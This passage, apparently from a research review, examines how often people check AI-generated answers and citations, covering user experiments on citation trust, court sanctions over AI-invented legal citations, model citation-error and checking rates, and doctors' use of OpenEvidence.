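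A model may find it difficult to judge how much harm an error could do. If it judged by subject, it would carefully support an answer about the history of surgery and give little support to one about how tightly to fasten a car's wheel nuts, where an error could do more harm. Stakes also differ between claims in the same answer. In a reply about making jam, most errors would be harmless, but a wrong claim about how to preserve vegetables safely could poison someone. And when the model's output feeds into another program, the model may be unable to tell from the question who will eventually rely on the answer.

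Asking users to state the stakes helps only if they answer accurately, and the way the model responds affects their incentive to do so. If the model refuses more often when the stakes are high, someone who wants an answer may say the question is for a novel. Users may instead exaggerate the stakes if that gets them more quotes and more careful work at no extra charge. An employee may also report only how an error would harm them personally and leave out the much greater harm to the firm. None of the studies in this section tested how often users misreport the stakes in these ways.

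An operator could discourage users from exaggerating the cost of an error by charging more for careful answers or making users wait longer for them. To guard against understatement, the operator could set a minimum level of care for each service, which users could raise but not lower. A hospital's system would then assume that a patient might receive any dose it was asked about, whatever the user said.

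## Experiments on how people check AI answers

Support for a claim helps readers catch errors only if they look at the support. Experiments with ordinary users suggest that many don't look, and that citations raise trust anyway.

### How often people look at citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 paid participants through the online study service Prolific. In March 2024, each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw valid citations, which were the top results of a web search for the answer, while others saw random links from other people's questions.

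Each citation appeared as a number that revealed a web address when someone moved the mouse over it. Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a number as checking. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once, and those 83 checked only about 2.3 of their ten answers on average.

Seeing a source's web address without opening the page is a very weak check. Some of the mouse movements were probably accidental, which may partly explain why people with five citations checked more often than people with one. The share of answers that anyone compared with a source was therefore probably well below 9.77%. But a wrong answer had no consequences for the people in the experiment, so skipping the check was often sensible.

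A comparison of nine chatbots found similarly low rates of checking references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates ask each chatbot set questions, such as why leaves change colour, and judge the accuracy of the answers. Even so, with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

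It is unclear from the main text whether these rates are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so a 12% click rate could mean about one click per answer or one click in every eight answers. The study had few students and used chatbots from July 2025, so it is only rough confirmation that people seldom open sources.

### What citations do to trust

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations raised it less than valid ones. When people looked at the addresses of random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result suggests that an irrelevant citation stops being persuasive once the reader sees where it leads.

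People also gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues explain this by saying that people check what they already doubt. Checking could also have lowered their trust, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because people chose which answers to check.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a pre-registered experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults. Participants read results for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. They trusted AI-written results more, and were more willing to share them with a friend, when the results included reference links. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

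The two studies got different results for bad citations, probably because the citations were bad in different ways. A link taken from a different question often has an obviously off-topic address, whereas an invented link can look right until someone opens it. If this explanation is correct, readers respond to what they can see without opening the source. The audits of research agents found that most links work and look relevant even when the page doesn't support the claim, so readers who only glance at the links would miss most of these failures.

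Li and Aral also found that people with greater trust in AI results spent less time evaluating them but clicked more. People also open links to read more about a subject, so clicking is not always a sign of doubt.

### Why surveys give higher figures

People report far more checking than these experiments observed. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-check AI answers against other sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verify answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never do, and 1.4% said they always do.

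Much of the gap arises because the surveys measure the share of people who ever check, while Ding and colleagues' 9.77% is the share of answers checked. Someone who checks one answer in ten at random has an 88% chance of checking at least one of 20 answers. So 84.6% of people could truthfully tell a survey that they check answers, even if 90% of answers go unchecked.

The surveys also count other ways of checking. Google was the most common tool in Kenya and Nigeria, used by 64.5% of respondents. Someone who ignored the citations and searched Google would be counted as checking in that survey, but not in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

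The populations also differ. Oyemike and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and professional networks; 95% were under 35, and 85% had tertiary education. These users may also have more reason to check answers, because models often know less about their countries. Among respondents who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they cross-check, compared with 80.8% of the others.

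Some people probably also overstate how much they check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded people's actions as they answered medical questions with AI help, and also asked them what they had done. In the group that saw ordinary AI answers, people said they had searched the internet for about 53% of questions, but the logs show a search for only 34%. A few may have searched in another window, which the logs would have missed.

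### When people check more

The same experiment shows that people check much more in some settings. Its 192 participants had no medical training, and each answered eight difficult questions. The AI's answers, half of which were wrong, appeared next to links and a search box. People who saw ordinary answers clicked a link for 56% of questions.

Another group also saw a diagram of the AI's argument, with an uncertainty score for each step. They clicked a link on only 32% of questions and ran a search on 25%. When the paper splits this group's results by whether the AI was right, it gives lower click rates, of 12% and 20%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some people evidently used the diagram instead of checking.

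The extra checking didn't lead to better answers. People were right 66% of the time with ordinary answers and 65% with the diagram. Those who saw ordinary answers accepted about half the AI's wrong answers. One participant reported careful searching and high confidence but got only half the questions right. A link to a medical page may not help a reader who can't interpret the page.

People check most when the evidence is on the same screen. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 people, who saw a claim, an AI's verdict on whether it was true, and two boxes that each opened to show a document with evidence. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Across eight claims, 64% of people opened both documents every time, and only three people never opened any. The paper cites earlier studies in which people followed links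 to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

Some of that difference must come from the task, since these participants were acting as fact-checkers, but it also fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. Adding a written explanation of the verdict again reduced checking. The share of people who opened everything fell from 83% to between 55% and 57%. People did not accept wrong verdicts significantly more or less often, so the explanations may have replaced some reading that they didn't need to do.

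### Timing three kinds of support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how long people take to check an answer and which errors they catch. They gave 162 people answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

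The researchers show how often people accepted wrong answers only in a chart, but the other figures imply it. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Accepted answers and accurate judgements both include the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting accuracy from acceptance leaves

0.3*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*)

For the explanation group, this difference is 86.5% − 80.8% = 5.7%, which gives a *w* of about 60%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

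| Support | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

People who read the explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read the paragraphs. They also accepted nearly all of the right answers, which made up 70% of the total, so their overall accuracy was similar, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. A developer who looked only at time and accuracy would therefore choose the explanation and miss the increase in accepted wrong answers.

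People shown the paragraphs tended to make the opposite mistake, rejecting an answer when none of the paragraphs clearly supported it. They caught most of the errors but also discarded some right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, and rejecting a right answer wastes $5 of work. Per 100 answers, readers shown the paragraphs would then catch two more errors than readers shown the explanation, at an extra cost of $79, mostly because they would reject 13 more right answers. The paragraphs are the better choice when an undetected error costs more than about $40. This assumes that people would be as alert with 5% of answers wrong as they were with 30%.

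For short answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the PDF than with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate with the PDF than with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. Reading the whole source may therefore be worth the extra time when a claim is complex.

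Two features of the experiment affect how far these results apply. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. A model that checked answers independently would probably mislead people less, but one that explains its own mistaken answer is in much the same position as the model in the experiment. The analysis also left out articles for which people had hardly opened the support, so the figures measure what people catch when they check, not how often they would choose to check.

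### Support that persuades without helping

Support that helps people catch errors should make them less likely to accept wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. Support that only persuades makes people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. By this standard, the paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment mostly helped people catch errors, while the explanations mostly persuaded them.

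Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast between explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, unless people noticed that an explanation contradicted itself. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But the researchers had chosen sources with correct information, so people could use them to catch wrong answers. A model's own citations may not contain the correct information.

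Showing the model's confidence can also persuade people to agree with it. In the medical experiment, shading each word by how uncertain the model was raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but did not improve accuracy. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting lowered trust whether it marked high or low confidence, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the design.

Warren and colleagues ran the largest test, an experiment with 5,151 US adults, alongside their survey and published it in October 2026. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and appeared with or without a factuality indicator. The indicators showed high or low confidence in one of three ways, used icons for sources, or combined icons with confident or doubtful wording.

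People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, respectively. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw a confidence signal, high confidence raised the rating by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, about the same as the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned the signals regardless of whether the answer was right, so they gave no information about accuracy and could only persuade. A well-calibrated signal would do more good, but only if readers understood it. In an earlier interview, one person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer and that she didn't need to.

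The choice of indicator made little difference. The source icons were part of a screenshot, so nobody could open them. The experiment therefore can't show whether real sources would have helped people find the errors.

### Whether people check more when more is at stake

People say that they check more when an error would matter more. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 38% of participants said they always verify answers, 51% selectively and 11% never. One participant described something close to the check-or-trust rule and reported being more likely to check when an error would have a greater impact, when the answer was harder to judge from existing knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical.

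The October 2026 experiment gives only indirect evidence of this. People trusted the medical answer less than the other two and rated it less accurate, but they were no better at telling a right dose from a wrong one. Their caution would therefore prevent harm only if it led them to check, which the experiment did not measure. The participants also had no patient to treat, so nothing was at stake for them even though the subject was serious.

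*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) varied the stakes directly. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group heard that the disease was mild and that good work would earn a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group heard that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus.

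With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each case but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. When the AI disagreed with a correct diagnosis, people were generally more likely to keep it if they thought for longer, but this link was weaker when the stakes were high. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement and deferred to the AI. The sample is small, and the advice came with no evidence to inspect, so the only extra checking people could do was to look at the same image again.

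Higher stakes had a better effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where people could choose whether to ask for an AI's advice. With money at stake, they asked for it less often and gave more correct answers, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no access to AI advice.

Neither of these experiments gave people a source to check. A better test would show everyone the same answer and quote, vary the stakes from question to question, and record who opens the source and which errors they catch. For now, the main evidence that ordinary users check cited answers more carefully when the stakes are higher is what they say about themselves.

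## Lawyers, courts and AI-generated citations

Lawyers have more reason to check than the people in those experiments. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it says, and a false citation can lead to a fine, a suspension or a lost case. Even so, courts keep finding citations that nobody checked.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to help oppose an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, records that their brief cited at least six cases that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the court and the airline questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the false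 cases instead of correcting the record. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The lawyers explained that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. That was a poor excuse for citing cases they had never read, but checking a legal citation often costs money.

### Four checks and what they cost

An American case citation gives the case's name, the volume and page where the opinion begins in a series of printed reports, and often the exact page that supports the point. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53. A case does start on page 348 of volume 995 in that series, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer who checked only that a case starts there would miss the error.

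| What the lawyer must confirm | What the check takes | What makes it costly |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists under that name | Looking up the reference | Free databases have gaps, so finding nothing does not prove that the case is invented |
| The quotation is exact | Searching the text of the opinion | The lawyer needs the full text |
| The cited page supports the point | Reading the page and judging what it establishes | Free copies often lack page numbers, and the judgement takes legal skill |
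| The case is still good law | Looking up how later courts have treated it | The free database CourtListener does not provide this |

Commercial databases cover all four checks but can charge up to $100 per query, and the official system for federal court records charges by the page. The price depends heavily on the country. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and according to one Canadian ruling, checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Nobody appears to have timed lawyers on each of the four checks, so it is hard to say how much of the burden comes from getting access to cases and how much from reading them.

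Even a lawyer who does all four can miss a serious error. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a brief may leave out a decision the court is bound to follow. Nothing in the brief shows that it is missing, so the only way to find it is to redo the research.

### A growing count

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had about 712 decisions on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 2,203 on 19 October, of which 1,264 dated from 2026.

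That leaves 939 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so some of the growth comes from finding older cases. Demir also reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Checking that the case exists would not have caught those errors.

In one of the harshest recent sanctions, a federal judge removed four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer and a local one. eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers on Both Sides of a Case Cite Fake Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that the out-of-state lawyers used AI for research and drafting, and that the local lawyers approved the filings without checking the citations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that the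 court reviewed briefs from both sides in November 2025 and could not find some of the authorities they cited.

Judge Sharion Aycock ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, and on 8 June 2026 she removed all four from the case. She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. In her order, quoted by 404 Media, she called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp". Four people had signed or approved the filings, but the second signature on each side added no protection because the local lawyers relied on their colleagues. One firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but Williams notes that it did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required.

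When the person filing doesn't check citations, opposing lawyers and court staff spend time searching for invented cases. In another case, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Most people who do this work are unlikely to recover anything close to that.

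### What the count says about how lawyers check

The count shows that some lawyers still file citations without checking them, despite three years of publicity. It doesn't measure how common this is, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The 1,264 decisions would amount to about one in a thousand if people filed 1.3 million such documents in 2026, but one in ten if they filed 13,000. Courts also miss some false citations, probably more often when the citation misdescribes a real case.

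The growth in false citations doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful, because AI use has grown too. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share with text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With an increase that large, the number of false citations could rise steeply even if people were checking more carefully than before.

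Case counts are also a poor basis for comparing groups. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. But small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so this doesn't establish that their lawyers check less than those at large firms. People representing themselves accounted for another 160 American cases. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar collection for Britain, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Sixty-four concern people representing themselves and 18 concern lawyers, but Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that these figures do not establish which group makes more errors.

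There is very little direct evidence of how lawyers check AI-generated citations. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that attorneys now check AI-written briefs before filing because the consequences of not checking are worse than the effort of checking. Its evidence is examples of sanctions and court orders, which show that skipping the check is risky but not that lawyers have stopped skipping it. Surveys that Williams cites found that about 40% of professional organisations used generative AI in 2026, and that nearly half of law firm respondents had no policy on it a year earlier. The surveys did not measure whether lawyers checked the cited cases.

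Lawyers also disagree about how well they checked citations before AI. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, an article on the Canadian legal site Slaw, claims that many litigators have long relied on summaries and on citations copied from earlier briefs. A commenter with more than 30 years in practice replied that he had never seen this. Liu and colleagues provide some firmer evidence. They ran an AI checker on excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and it found more than ten citation errors that people had made.

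There is slightly more evidence about people without lawyers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems. A minority described checking the advice, for example by comparing several models or asking other Reddit users, though others may have checked without saying so.

### How often the tools invent or misuse cases

Much of the debate about legal AI rests on a preregistered Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025. It tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search a legal database before answering, some of which their sellers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The products gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Those versions are now old, and the study compared them with GPT-4, so the figures are not a guide to current products. But the problem has not disappeared.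 Demir describes an October 2026 ruling on filings whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer general models invent fewer cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match.

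| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | Over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o version, mid-2024 | 1.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.6% | 74% |

The last column is calculated as if errors were independent. In practice they probably cluster, so more briefs would have no errors and some would have several.

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, and the difference is too large to be chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to look up. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so current models may do better. But as long as newer models cite more cases per document, a falling error rate won't necessarily reduce the amount of checking.

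Under the check-or-trust rule, looking up every case is worthwhile at any of these rates. Suppose a lookup costs $5 of a lawyer's time and always exposes an invented case, and an invented case that reaches the court costs the lawyer $5,000, as in *Mata*. The lookup is then worthwhile if more than one citation in 1,000 is invented, and even the best model in the table invented more than one in 100.

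Some lawyers skip the lookup because they badly underestimate the error rate. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Others told courts that they had no time. A lawyer may also expect the court to miss an invented case. If the court notices only one in ten, the lawyer's expected loss from each one falls to $500, and the lookup saves the lawyer money only when more than 1% of citations are false. This calculation leaves out the client's loss, which may be much larger.

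Models also struggle when the case a lawyer needs doesn't exist. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 excerpts from court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model must pick which of five options states what that case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 excerpts replaced the right answer with a similar-sounding decision from another case. Six ordinary language models picked a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of those excerpts. They were mostly cheap models set to do little reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. But the test is much like a lawyer's request for authority on a point that no court has decided, where a plausible wrong case is worse than no answer.

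### Using a model to check the citations

Software could do some of the checking for lawyers who have too little time. To test this, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 legal excerpts, mostly from real briefs into which they had inserted errors. The errors were cases that did not exist, names that did not match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false descriptions of what a court decided. The researchers gave several models tools for searching CourtListener and the web, and asked them to find the errors.

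GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. These figures imply that, for every 100 errors in a set of documents, GPT-5 would miss 16 and wrongly flag roughly 120 passages, while Claude would miss 37 and wrongly flag roughly 20.

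| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in the researchers' system | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 63 | 37 | 20 |

GPT-5 finds about 21 more errors than Claude and raises about 100 more false alarms, so it is the better choice when missing an error is more than about five times as bad as investigating a false alarm. A firm might sensibly use GPT-5 for an appeal and Claude for an internal memo. About a quarter of the citations in the test set contained an error. The share in real briefs is probably lower, so GPT-5 would raise more extra false alarms for each extra error it found.

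Access to sources limits these systems as well as people. GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the false descriptions, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that could not be found on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged a quarter and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. The test did not include cases that later courts had overruled.

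Models also misjudge pages they can read, so better access would not solve the whole problem. *Is this Citation on Point?* gave fourteen versions of leading models a paragraph of legal writing and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the page supported the point. The researchers had corrupted some citations in one of three ways. The results here are for court opinions.

| What was wrong with the citation | Share that models caught |
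|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95% to 100% |
| Another case cited nearby in the same document | 74% to 93% |
| The right case but the wrong page | 37% to 61% |

On court opinions, models accepted 39% to 63% of citations to the wrong page, usually because the page was on the same topic. They did better on briefs, where they accepted 17% to 48%. Telling GPT-5.4 to reason at length raised its score on court opinions by 11 points, but it still accepted 40% of the wrong citations.

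Some of those misses may not be errors. A court can make the same point on two pages, so a citation with a changed page number is sometimes still correct. Three legal analysts agreed with the researchers' labels 88% of the time on a small sample of the court opinions, so some labels may be wrong, but too few to explain results as low as 37%.

Models that caught more wrong pages also tended to flag more valid citations. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions but flagged 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. Telling models to verify that the cited page supported the claim raised the detection rate by 10 to 28 percentage points but also produced more false alarms.

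Checking answers with a different kind of model is a cheaper way to reduce errors. Demir tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone made the wrong decision on 18.4% of the excerpts. When a program accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, this fell to 9.4%, and computing costs rose by about 1%. But the share of excerpts sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

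That trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review, which it almost certainly does in a court filing. If a wrong citation costs ten times as much, the best setting for most pairs of models sends more than half of all excerpts to a person and lets through at most about 2% wrong citations. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio and leaves the choice to the lawyer. The right setting is likely to differ between a first draft and an appeal.

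### Whether checking cancels the savings

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible benefit for lawyers because any gain in efficiency brings a matching increase in the need to check its work. Lawyers must check everything a model produces, he says, because models have no reliable connection to the facts, lawyers can't see how a model reached its answer, and they have strict duties to be honest and not to mislead the court. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls his claim about negligible benefit a hypothesis, and adds that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers come to trust AI more.

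The article on Slaw replies that Yuvaraj has no data from practising lawyers and no measurements of how long they take. It also argues that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and experts, that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, and that nobody should judge legal AI by using ChatGPT for legal research. It criticises Yuvaraj for devoting only a paragraph to lawyers who never go to court, many of whom draft contracts. The article gives no timings of its own and only refers to a study of firms that use these tools.

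Much of the disagreement is about whether checking AI output is extra work. A lawyer has to read a case before citing it, whether a database or a model found it, so the reading isn't extra work. But the commenter on Slaw points out that a lawyer who uses a database never has to establish that a case doesn't exist, which can take a long time.

Suppose a model saves a lawyer three hours on a brief with 20 citations, before any extra checking. The lawyer still saves time overall if the extra checking takes less than nine minutes per citation. If the only extra work is a three-minute lookup for each citation, the lawyer saves two hours. If each citation takes twelve extra minutes, the lawyer loses an hour. If the model produces 40 citations for the same brief, the break-even point falls to four and a half minutes per citation.

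Under the check-or-trust rule, the amount of checking worth doing does not depend on how quickly the model wrote the draft. This arithmetic therefore gives no reason for checking to rise with the time saved, as Yuvaraj's hypothesis requires. The time saved disappears when errors are common, sources are hard to open and the stakes are high, conditions that fit a court brief better than most legal work. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction between low-stakes tasks, where checking is light, and core legal work, where it is heavy.

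There seem to be no good measurements of how much net time AI saves lawyers. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders said they could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. The closest evidence from other fields is Ahuja's test on financial documents, where stating sources and confidence roughly halved the amount a reviewer had to inspect. Legal tools could be tested the same way.

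### What the rules require

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer should check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Newer rules and proposals are more specific about citations.

| Rule | Status | What the lawyer or signer must ensure |
|---|---|---|
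| New York, Part 161 | In effect since June 2026; its model rule applies where a judge adopts it | The filing contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material |
| Texas, court rules | Preliminary approval in June 2026 | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| California, rule on candour to the court | Proposed; comment period closed in August 2026, not adopted as of October | Cited authorities exist and are accurate |

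Since September 2025, California has required its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI. The State Bar's proposal would extend a duty of verification to lawyers.

The Texas wording clearly covers the first two of the four checks. A holding is what a court decided, so the Texas proposal also covers an invented account of the decision. But a real case that supports the point weakly, or that a later court has overruled, is not fabricated. The word "accurate" in the California proposal could cover more, depending on how courts read it.

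These duties apply equally to a parking dispute and a murder appeal. That makes sense for the quickest check, looking up a citation, which takes so little effort that it is worthwhile in almost any filing. Reading every cited page closely takes more work, so the flexible standard in Opinion 512 suits it better, provided that lawyers can judge how much checking a task needs.

Williams argues that lawyers can't yet tell when an AI tool's output needs checking. They would need to know how often the tool fails at a particular task, how serious those failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them, which are the probability, loss and detection rate in the check-or-trust rule. Existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at particular times, so courts have turned to training, checklists and signatures. Williams suggests shared tests for each kind of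 legal task, and software that firms could use to test tools on their own confidential documents.

People who represent themselves have a harder time checking citations than lawyers do, because they usually lack a commercial database. In New York, judges who adopt the model rule still hold them to the same standard as lawyers. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend free public access to all case law, guidance for these litigants, and better checking tools. Higher penalties give people more reason to check, but they don't help someone who can't afford access to the cases.

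## Doctors and AI answers with references

A doctor who consults an AI tool between patients is usually the only person who sees the references, whereas a lawyer who files a false citation faces an opponent with a good reason to look for it. If the AI's answer to the doctor is wrong, most of the harm falls on the patient.

In the United States, many doctors use OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature and lists its sources. A *JAMA* study from October 2026 counted 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, according to a summary on the French-language site iamedicale.org (*OpenEvidence*, 2026). About 33% concerned treatment and 14% diagnosis. The study describes how clinicians use the tool but doesn't assess whether its answers are right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network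 licenses content to the tool.

### What the reader sees

*OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) is a review, written for health librarians, of the tool of the same name. A doctor types a question in ordinary language, which can include case details, and gets a summary of the research, a list of linked references and a suggested follow-up question. Advertising pays for the service, so it is free to verified health professionals in the US and Canada. Registered users can also ask for a longer report, called DeepConsult.

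EvidenceGrade, a feature OpenEvidence launched in July 2026, helps doctors judge how good the sources are. It rates the quality of the literature using GRADE, a standard framework for assessing medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). A high grade is a reason to trust a study, but the answer may still misreport what the study found.

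The list of references can also change from one month to the next. Martyniuk and McNeil asked DeepConsult about cervical screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30, and got 13 references in April 2026 and 23 in May. The matching article in UpToDate, an older reference work with named authors, had 74. This was only one question, but a doctor who had checked the April answer would have had at least ten new references to check in May.

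### Real references, untested support

The largest audit of these references is *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, by Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026). They gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated, although three abstracts had attribution errors. The true rate of fabrication is therefore probably well under 0.1% for prompts like these.

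Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the clinical claims. Answers had 33 references on average, so a doctor who spent one minute on each abstract would need over half an hour per answer.

Smaller studies also found that the references are real. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), which concerns surgery for a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33. Of the other 28, most were vague mentions of guidelines and five were fabricated.

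A newer model that gives better references can still get the details of those references wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5 Using the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines* (2026) found that 49% of ChatGPT-5's citations were correct in every detail. The scoring counted a small typing error the same as a wrong author, so many of the other citations may have led to the right paper. The study did not test whether the papers supported the claims, so a doctor could use at most 49% of the citations without correcting or replacing them.

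*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources that it cited accurately. The tool did best on structured questions that guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied on complex cases.

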